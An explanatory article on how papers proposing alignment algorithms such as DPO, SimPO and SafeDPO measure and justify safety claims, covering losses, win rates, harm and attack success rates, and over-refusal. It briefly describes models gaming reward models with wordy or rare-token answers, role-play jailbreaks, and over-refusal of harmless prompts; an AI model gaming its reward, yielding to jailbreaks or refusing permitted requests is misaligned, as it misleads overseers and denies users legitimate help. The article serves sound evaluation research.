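# How papers on new alignment algorithms measure and support their safety claims

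## How a new alignment method is trained, scored and described

To build a large language model, developers first train a neural network on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering it. For example, a base model may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

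Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining and turns the predictor into a usable assistant. A method paper is a research paper whose main contribution is a new algorithm or objective for post-training. There are many method papers, and they often state that the new method makes models better aligned, more harmless or safer. How far a reader can rely on these claims depends on what the method trains the model to do and what the paper measures.

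### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization

Method papers usually divide post-training into two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers gather prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. The loss for one example, which training reduces, is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks.

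The next stage, preference optimization, trains the model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator (a person or another language model) has marked as preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. However, the label doesn't show why the annotator preferred a response. It may have been correct, longer or kinder, or it may have declined to explain how to pick a lock. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Over Substance*, call such preferences "undifferentiated" because nobody has to justify them or connect them to a stated criterion.

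Large developers now do much more than this. Lambert describes recipes that add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and finish by merging several specialist models into one. Many of these recipes still include preference training and some old data. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses prompts from HH, Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset, which has separate helpful and harmless parts.

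### From a choice between two answers to a loss

Training needs a number to optimize, and a pile of choices does not supply one directly. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a judge prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

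Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning. So do scores of 7 and 6, or −4 and −5, because adding a constant to every score leaves the probability unchanged. The model therefore ranks the responses to a prompt but has no zero point separating acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. If both answers in a pair explain how to break into a house, one still wins, and training favours it over the other.

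The model also requires a consistency that real judges may lack. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example: if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then under the model A must beat C about 78% of the time.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network $r_\phi$ that estimates the hidden score, to a set of preference pairs. They then adjust the language model to maximize

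$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses to the training prompts. The second penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy taken after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in that term is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

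Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, and it is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. Lambert notes that when developers optimize too hard against this estimate, models learn to produce wordy, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, or even strings of rare tokens that happen to get high scores. The objective uses the same reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, unless the designers add a separate harm score and limit it, as some safety methods do.

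Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best model, in other words, takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Now the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can compute straight from preference pairs:

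$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") response to the prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs in the dataset. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ keep their earlier meanings. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the frozen reference. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of $y_w$ and halving that of $y_l$ brings the loss down to 0.63.

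The DPO loss can also fall when both responses become less likely. If the preferred response drops to half its old probability and the losing one to a quarter, the loss still falls, to 0.66. Lambert treats this as one of DPO's core weaknesses, since the lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair. Marking a refusal as the preferred answer therefore does not guarantee that the trained model refuses more often.

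*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with seven of its many variants. Identity Preference Optimization replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, Simple Preference Optimization drops the reference model and adds a fixed margin, and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. All eight methods train on prompts that each have a winning and a losing response. None has a term for harm, so anything a model learns about harm at this stage comes from the responses that annotators happened to mark.

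### What the scores count

Once the model exists, its makers need to compare it with something. The commonest score is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response. If the judge prefers the new model on 120 of 200 prompts, the win rate is 60%. Zhang and Ranganath write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(y_0\mid x)}\big[\,p(\ell = 1 \mid x, y_0, y)\,\big]$$

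where $p(x)$ is the distribution of prompts, $y$ comes from the new model, $y_0$ comes from the baseline, and $\ell = 1$ means that the judge prefers $y$. The formula makes plain that a win rate belongs to a particular choice of prompts, baseline and judge. If only 10 of the 200 prompts ask for something harmful, the model's behaviour on those 10 can move the result by five percentage points at most.

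A judge is the person, language model or classifier that compares or grades the responses. Judges make mistakes, which affect the score. For example, if a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, then out of 100 responses of which 20 are harmful, it will on average flag 18 harmful and 8 harmless ones, for a reported rate of 26%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and conclude from it that two equally safe models can receive different scores if the judge errs more often on one model's responses.

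The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, with no comparison to a baseline. A model that gives 24 harmful answers to 300 such requests has a rate of 8%. The requests usually come from a fixed prompt set, which is the same for every model tested. The rate also depends on what counts as a harmful answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, grades each response on two scales from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most kinds of hazard, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation, so an answer that condemns a crime but gives step-by-step instructions for it still counts.

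The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to get a harmful response that succeed. If a tester rewrites the same 300 requests as role-play scenes and the model answers 90 of them harmfully, the attack success rate is 30%, compared with 8% for the plain requests. Many papers use the term loosely. Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies of jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals) often report a "baseline" attack success rate for unaltered requests, which is really a harmful-response rate. The attack success rate also depends on how many times the tester tries each request. A request that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries.

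A model can do well on all of these harm scores by refusing to answer. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". Papers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. A common example, used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a question about how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means stopping a computer program. A model that refuses 35 of 250 harmless prompts has an over-refusal rate of 14%. Definitions vary slightly. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also counts partial refusals, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also counts indirect ones. A drop in harmful answers is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) observes that the model may have learned to tell harmful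 requests from harmless ones, or may only have become more reluctant to answer at all.

### Four claims and one word

Each score fits a different kind of claim. The table lists four kinds, from the weakest assurance of safety to the strongest, with invented examples.

| Claim | What its author asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Judges prefer the new model's responses to a baseline's | It wins 60% of 200 comparisons with a DPO model |
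| Harmlessness | The model answers harmful requests harmfully less often, on a named set of prompts | 8% of 300 listed requests, down from 15% |
| Robustness | That harmlessness holds against named attacks at a stated effort | 30% under role-play rewriting with one try per request, down from 50% |
| Deployment | A system is safe to use in a given setting | A pharmacy chain can offer the assistant to its customers |

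The order concerns safety only. A model can be more harmless than its baseline and still lose most comparisons, for instance by refusing too much, so a preference claim does not follow from a harmlessness claim. A deployment claim goes beyond the three rows above it because it also covers the filters around the model, the tools it can reach, the people who use it and the damage a mistake could do. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from the principle that evaluation concerns a particular claim and that stronger claims need more evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues add a distinction that applies to all four rows. Saying that one figure exceeds another on the test prompts is a description. Saying that it would do so on other prompts is an inference, and calling the model "safer" as a result is a value judgement about what the figure represents.

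Authors seldom label their claims this way, and the word "aligned" makes it easy to pass from one to the next. Here is an abstract for an imaginary method:

> Aligning language models with human preferences is still costly. We introduce Quill, a preference-optimization loss that needs no reference model. Models trained with Quill are better aligned than DPO models, winning 61% of comparisons on a standard set of chat prompts. The improvement in alignment also holds for harmful requests and across three model sizes. Quill is thus a simple way to train aligned assistants that are safe to deploy.

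In the abstract, "better aligned" is at first a claim about preference, and the 61% win rate on chat prompts supports it. The next sentence says the alignment "extends to harmful requests", which sounds like a claim about harmlessness. If a judge only picked which of two answers to a harmful request it preferred, nobody has counted harmful answers. "Robust" accurately describes the results across model sizes, but a reader who has just seen "harmful requests" will probably think it means robust to attacks. The last sentence uses "aligned" to mean fit for release, although the win rate is the only number in the abstract. Real abstracts also make claims that go beyond preference. Feuer and colleagues list less harm, better reasoning and more accurate answers among the improvements that researchers have claimed based only or almost only on preference scores.

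Researchers disagree about what evidence a method paper needs to support a safety claim. Some hold that preference results are enough, because the method receives only preference pairs, and Zhang and Ranganath prove that a form of win rate is the only evaluation such data can ground without further assumptions. Others hold that safety needs its own score, because a single preference mixes harm with style, length and usefulness. Feuer and colleagues measure harmlessness separately for this reason. The most demanding researchers want tests the method was not built to pass. These include held-out benchmarks, which were not used in training or in choosing the method or its settings. They also include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker picks inputs in response to the particular model or defence, and behavioural audits, which are open-ended investigations, usually over several turns, that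 try to draw out unwanted behaviour. Maple and colleagues give the basic argument for such tests, that a system may refuse a plain harmful request but respond differently when the same request is presented as role play.

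## The case for judging a method by pairwise preference

Researchers who accept a win rate as the main evidence for a new method start from what the method is meant to do. A loss such as DPO's takes only preference pairs as input, so its inventor can promise only that judges like those who labelled the pairs will prefer the trained model's responses. Comparing responses tests that promise directly. Results on a test of arithmetic or refusals also depend on whether the annotators happened to reward those things, which the inventor of the loss doesn't control.

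Open-ended text also has few other measures of quality. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but nobody has a formula for the quality of a summary or of advice about a relationship. Rafailov and colleagues gave this reason for using win rates when they introduced DPO in 2023. They measured the true reward in the one task where they had it, and had a judge compare outputs in the others.

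The case also rests on experimental control. If a model improves after training with both a new loss and better data, either change could be the cause. Method papers can avoid this problem by training every method from the same starting model on the same preference pairs. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared their new loss with eight others in this way, using four starting models. They also tuned the training settings for every method, because they suspected that earlier papers had made rival methods look weak by tuning them too little. After tuning, many variants of DPO did no better than DPO itself.

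Two studies suggest that such control matters. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) keeps DPO training fixed and varies the data, and a carefully selected mixture beat larger individual datasets. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) covers 20 variants of DPO, each trained five times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It estimates that changing the loss shifts scores by about one percentage point, compared with about ten for the general type of training and about fifty for the size of the model. An effect that small would be undetectable if the data changed too, but it also means that a well-controlled comparison may isolate a difference that hardly matters. The scores in this study include school mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, so the losses could still differ more in win rate.

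### The DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They mainly compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers commonly used for RLHF.

In the first task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so no judge was needed. The classifier also labelled the training data, which had four continuations, and so six pairs, for each of 25,000 openings. The researchers plotted each model's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference model, over 22 training runs. DPO achieved the highest average reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier. This is good evidence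 that DPO optimizes its own objective well.

The second task was to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0 (higher temperatures make a model's choice of words more random). These figures don't come from comparing the two methods directly with each other. PPO was also more sensitive to temperature, and at high settings it could fall to the level of the untrained base model. The same models were then tested on news articles without retraining. Both now usually lost to the reference summaries, but DPO still did better, winning 36% of comparisons to PPO's 26%.

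For the third task, single-turn dialogue, the researchers used the HH dataset of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses, one of which a person had preferred. They had no fine-tuned model for this task, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference model for DPO. On test dialogues with a single exchange, GPT-4 compared the model's response with the one a person had preferred and chose the more helpful. A win rate above 50% therefore means that GPT-4 chose the model's response more often than the human-preferred one.

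DPO passed that mark. The only other method that came close sampled 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for ordinary use. But the dialogue task has no proper comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a public model trained with PPO on the HH data but could not get it to do better than the base model, so they treated the 128-sample method as a rough substitute for PPO.

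The abstract of the DPO paper claims that the method can make models "align with human preferences as well as or better than existing methods". This is a claim about preference, and the experiments support it for the tasks tested if GPT-4 is a fair substitute for human judges.

### The human check of GPT-4

To find out whether it was, Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in science and engineering. Each volunteer judged 25 pairs of summaries, but one finished too late to be counted. One summary in every pair came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. The other came from DPO, from a model with only supervised fine-tuning, or from PPO at temperature 1, which writes much worse summaries.

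The researchers also tried two instructions for GPT-4. In the simple one, they asked which summary better covered the important points. In the concise one, they added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details.

| | DPO | Fine-tuning only | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate according to people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, concise instruction | 54% | 32% | 12% |
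| Win rate according to GPT-4, simple instruction | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, concise instruction | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, simple instruction | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Two people agree with each other | 65% | not measured | 87% |

The paper labels the first row "respondents", but the row gives the number of individual judgements. Two volunteers judged each pair in the DPO and PPO columns, and one judged each pair in the middle column.

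In comparisons of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer about as often as two volunteers agreed with each other. That is a sensible standard for a matter of taste, but a judge can meet it and still give the wrong win rate. GPT-4 agreed with people on individual pairs slightly more often with the simple instruction than with the concise one, yet the simple instruction produced a win rate for DPO of 47%, which would have made PPO the winner, while people's judgments gave 58%. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the simple instruction led GPT-4 to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they used the concise one for their main results. They could make that choice only because they had collected human judgments. Even with the concise instruction, GPT-4's win rate for the model with fine-tuning only was 11 points below the human figure.

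The check covered summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers did not compare GPT-4's judgments of dialogue with people's, and no volunteer judged whether a response was safe. In one dialogue example in the paper's appendix, a user asks what 7 plus 2 is, and the preferred response in the dataset is "11". The DPO model answers nine, then rambles about an invented method of learning arithmetic. GPT-4 chose "11" and called it accurate, an error the researchers point out. The agreement figures for summaries therefore neither validate the dialogue results nor measure harm.

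### SimPO's stated limits

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO mainly on three benchmarks with language-model judges. For AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard (500 questions), GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. For MT-Bench (80 questions), a judge grades each answer from 1 to 10. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard.

The SimPO paper says in its limitations section that the method "does not explicitly consider safety and honesty aspects", which it calls crucial for real-world use. It adds that UltraFeedback, the source of its training prompts, focuses mainly on helpfulness, and that future work should use data and tests with more emphasis on safety. Papers should report preference results this way, so that readers know judges preferred the answers but nobody has shown them to be safer.

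Meng and colleagues end the same paragraph less carefully, saying that SimPO models' high scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, show a "potential for safety alignment". But a model can avoid repeating misconceptions and still explain how to build a weapon. The scores are also less consistent than the sentence suggests. SimPO scored highest with two of the four starting models, but DPO beat it by 53.1 to 50.7 with one of the others.

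The appendix shows more clearly that a judge can really prefer a model's answers without the model being better overall. When Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to Llama-3-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the length of answers, rose from 26.0% to 44.7%. But its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 68.7 to 50.7. DPO caused a similar fall. Meng and colleagues suggest that the training data or settings may have caused the drop.

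### How many papers rely on preference alone

Feuer and colleagues surveyed 19 post-training papers published between 2022 and 2024. They found that 80% of the methods from 2024 had been evaluated only by pairwise preference, up from 50% in 2023. The share that relied only on language-model judges rose from 37.5% to 70%.

These percentages come from a survey of only 19 papers, with one from 2022, eight from 2023 and ten from 2024. The rise from 50% to 80% is from four of eight papers to eight of ten, and the rise in judge-only papers is from three of eight to seven of ten. Eight of the 19 papers concern supervised fine-tuning rather than preference optimization. Among the papers that Feuer and colleagues class purely as preference optimization, one of three relied on preference alone in 2023 and five of six in 2024. The share rises here too, but with so few papers the exact percentages are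 not very reliable. The classification is also somewhat strict. It lists SimPO as having only judge-based results, although the SimPO paper's appendix reports six tests with fixed answers.

No comparable count of method papers seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. The nearest is *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which covers the much wider field of text generation, including translation and summarization. It used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers at four conferences. Language-model judges appeared in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period from 2020. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a language-model judge against people, so the DPO paper was more careful than most later papers. The 46% isn't comparable to the 70% of Feuer and colleagues, because it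 includes papers that used a judge along with other measures, as nearly all of them did.

Individual method papers continue the practice. For example, *LSC-DPO* (2026), from October, compares a new version of DPO with ten other methods, mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. It also reports pairwise win rates on the helpful and harmless parts of HH.

### Whether preference training satisfies users on average

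*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025, NeurIPS) questions whether a model trained on preferences even gives people what they prefer, an assumption behind everything so far. People want different things, but RLHF and DPO fit a single set of scores to everyone's choices.

In their model, user $i$ gets a utility $u_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 from response $x$, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

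$$\sigma\big(k\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with separate scores for each user. The constant $k$ sets how reliably users pick the response they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the DPO loss.) They then define the distortion of a training method as

$$\text{distortion} = \sup\;\frac{\text{highest average utility of any permitted model}}{\text{average utility of the model that the method produces}}$$

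The averages are over all users, and a permitted model is one that stays within a set KL divergence of the reference model. The supremum (sup) is the worst case over all possible populations of users, reference models and divergence limits, when the method has as many comparisons as it needs. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best permitted model, while a distortion of 3 would mean that users might get only a third of the utility that model would give them.

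Some loss is unavoidable, because a choice between two responses doesn't show how much the chooser cares. Suppose that 19% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. Let $k$ be 4.6, so that a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. The first group then chooses A in 99% of comparisons and the second group in 39%, so A wins about half of all comparisons. But A's average utility is 0.19, and B's is only 0.08. These comparisons provide no training signal in favour of A, and a win rate would show a tie.

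Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is about 2.34 when $k$ is 4.6. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in the analysis, do worse. Without a limit on divergence, their distortion is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in $k$. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, it can be arbitrarily large.

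The exponential case arises when the training pairs differ greatly from the reference model's own responses. Suppose most pairs include a response C that the reference model almost never gives. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how often each is preferred to C, and B can get the higher score even if A is far better for the average user. The limit on divergence stops the trained model from giving C, so it gives B.

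Defenders of the preference view can answer that the best method in this analysis depends on win rates. Nash learning looks for a model that no permitted rival beats in more than half of comparisons. Those rivals include the model with the highest average utility, so the chosen model wins at least half of its comparisons against that one. Gölz and colleagues derive the guarantee of 2.34 from an inequality they prove between win rates and average utility, and they call the figure quite reasonable for a worst case. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the training pairs do come from the reference model. They also study one prompt at a time, so the results don't cover how a model generalizes across prompts.

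This answer defends training on preference data better than it defends DPO. Developers like to reuse public datasets, so the training pairs often don't match the reference model. In the DPO dialogue experiment, an unknown model had written the HH responses, and Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred ones partly to reduce this mismatch.

The inequality also limits what a win rate can show. If users prefer a new model's responses to the baseline's at least half the time, and $k$ is 4.6, the inequality guarantees only that the new model's average utility is at least 43% of the baseline's. A model can therefore win most comparisons and still have lower average utility than the baseline. Gölz and colleagues make the same point about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Meng and colleagues report that a SimPO model ranked first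 on that leaderboard among models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

Despite these problems, a claim about preference holds if it is limited to what the judges chose. A claim that users are better off needs some measure of how strong their preferences are. Neither claim covers people outside the conversation. If a user asks how to track a former partner's phone, an answer that works raises the user's utility and counts in the model's favour, but the former partner's preferences are not measured.

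## The case for separate safety labels and a separate safety score

A single preference label combines how useful an answer is to the user with how dangerous it is to other people. For example, instructions for tracking a former partner's phone could help the user but endanger the former partner. Many researchers therefore want annotators to label safety separately, new methods to train on those labels, and papers to report a separate safety score.

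*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is frustrated with a pet and asks how to get away with abusing it. One response offers tactics, such as spreading the cruelty over weeks and preparing an alibi, while the other suggests yoga, deep breathing and talking to somebody. An annotator who judges only how well a response follows the request should prefer the first, and DPO would then make the model more likely to suggest such tactics.

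Kim and colleagues use PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset from Peking University. For each pair of responses, annotators separately recorded which is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. The last label draws a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which the Bradley-Terry model lacks.

### Rewarding helpfulness under a limit on harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns these labels into two models. A reward model $r$ learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model $c$ learns from the safety labels. The cost $c(x,y)$ is above zero if the response $y$ is unsafe, and zero or below if it is safe. The ideal objective, as Kim and colleagues write it, is

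$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0$$

for every prompt $x$ and every response $y$ that the model can give. The part to be maximized is the ordinary RLHF objective. The condition rules out unsafe responses completely, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for one.

Developers can't check every possible response, so Safe RLHF and several later methods replace the condition with a limit on the average:

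$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \hat{C}$$

The developers choose the limit $\hat{C}$ on the average cost of a model's answers. Limiting the average is much easier than limiting the cost of every answer, but it lets safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose 95 of a model's 100 answers have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of +10. The average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero, although one answer in twenty is harmful.

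Safe RLHF enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda$ that sets how heavily harm is penalized. Training maximizes the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. This takes six networks: the model, its frozen reference, the reward model, the cost model, and two more that predict future reward and cost during reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues report that the whole process took almost ten hours, while SafeDPO, which needs only the model and its reference, took 23 minutes.

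### How SafeDPO changes the training pairs

Kim and colleagues return to the strict condition and build it into the data. They imagine a reward that equals $r$ for safe responses and minus infinity for unsafe ones. DPO starts from a formula for the best model that contains the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$. With the new reward in place of $r$, this factor is zero for an unsafe response, so the best model never gives one.

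Under this imagined reward a safe response always beats an unsafe one, and the safety labels show which is which. SafeDPO therefore needs no cost model. It processes each pair by a simple rule:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both responses are unsafe, discard the pair.

In the pet example, the rule makes yoga the winner. When both answers are harmful, plain DPO still trains the model to favour one of them, and discarding the pair prevents this. But the model then learns nothing from that prompt at this stage, and it may most need training on prompts that drew two harmful answers.

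SafeDPO then applies the DPO loss with one addition:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l) - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winner and loser after processing, and $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The safety margin $\Delta$ makes training push the two responses further apart than plain DPO would, but only when the winner is safe and the loser is unsafe, because otherwise $h_l - h_w$ is zero.

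The main experiments use $\Delta = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which push the model strongly toward safe responses. Before training, the loss on a safe-unsafe pair is about 10, compared with 0.69 in plain DPO. The push falls to half its full strength only once the ratio of the safe response's probability to the unsafe one's has grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. This is less extreme than it looks because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens, so for responses of a hundred tokens the average is a factor of 2.7 per token. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin $\Delta$ leaves the theoretical optimum unchanged, but in practice a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

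### Zero risk at the optimum

The proof assumes feasibility, meaning that for every prompt the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least some fixed $\delta > 0$. This is necessary because the formula for the best model only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so it can't produce a safe response that the reference model never gives. Kim and colleagues consider the assumption mild because a model can always refuse. A reference model that responds safely to each prompt once in a thousand tries satisfies it, but the training data may then contain few examples of safe responses.

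Given this assumption, the optimal model gives every unsafe response a probability of exactly zero. Trained language models can approach this optimum but not reach it, because they normally compute token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero. The loss on a safe-unsafe pair also has no minimum, since it keeps shrinking as the model favors the safe response more strongly, and Kim and colleagues stop training after three passes through the data. Their proof concerns average losses under correct safety labels, but annotators make mistakes and the dataset has only about 27,000 training entries. The proof also doesn't cover how the model generalizes to requests unlike those in the dataset.

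Their own test results make the difference visible. Of 798 responses from the trained SafeDPO model, a cost model marked 25 as unsafe.

### What the SafeDPO experiments found

Kim and colleagues took their training data and their main test set of about 3,000 entries from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, on the same dataset and used the result as the starting point for SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and three versions of DPO. One DPO version used the helpfulness labels, another used the harmlessness labels, and the third used the helpfulness labels but dropped every pair with an unsafe winner. They also tested two released models trained with SACPO, a method that aligns a model in separate steps.

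Each model gave one response to each test prompt. A response counted as safe under a released cost model if its cost was zero or below, and under GPT-4 if its harmlessness grade was above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Kim and colleagues also used XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the XSTest responses.

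| Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Safe on XSTest's harmful prompts | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 45.5% | 53.0% | not reported | not reported |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 43.4% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels, safe winners only | 49.8% | 58.7% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 75.7% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
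| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 85.5% | 94.1% | 84.5% | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 12.4% |

The second row is the best evidence here for separate labels. Training on helpfulness preferences made the model less safe, according to both judges. This version also got the highest helpfulness score from a reward model, so a paper that reported only that score would have shown only an improvement. Dropping the pairs with unsafe winners helped only a little.

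SafeDPO has the highest share of safe responses in every column, but it refused 31 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 8. Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's higher refusal rate to the strict condition, which may make the model cautious about anything that looks like a harmful request.

It is less clear how much of SafeDPO's lead comes from the rule for pairs. When Kim and colleagues added the same margin to DPO with harmlessness labels, the share of safe responses rose from 77% to 94%, which is higher than Safe RLHF's. They conclude that the margin alone is insufficient, and none of the DPO versions matched SafeDPO. But they also report that SafeDPO without a margin only roughly matches Safe RLHF, so the margin probably accounts for a good part of the lead.

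Kim and colleagues also asked five people to judge responses to 100 of the test questions, with two responses per question from each of three models. The raters judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, a much smaller difference than in the cost model's results. For the model with supervised fine-tuning alone, they judged only 43% of responses safe but 87% helpful, compared with about 50% helpful for each of the other two.

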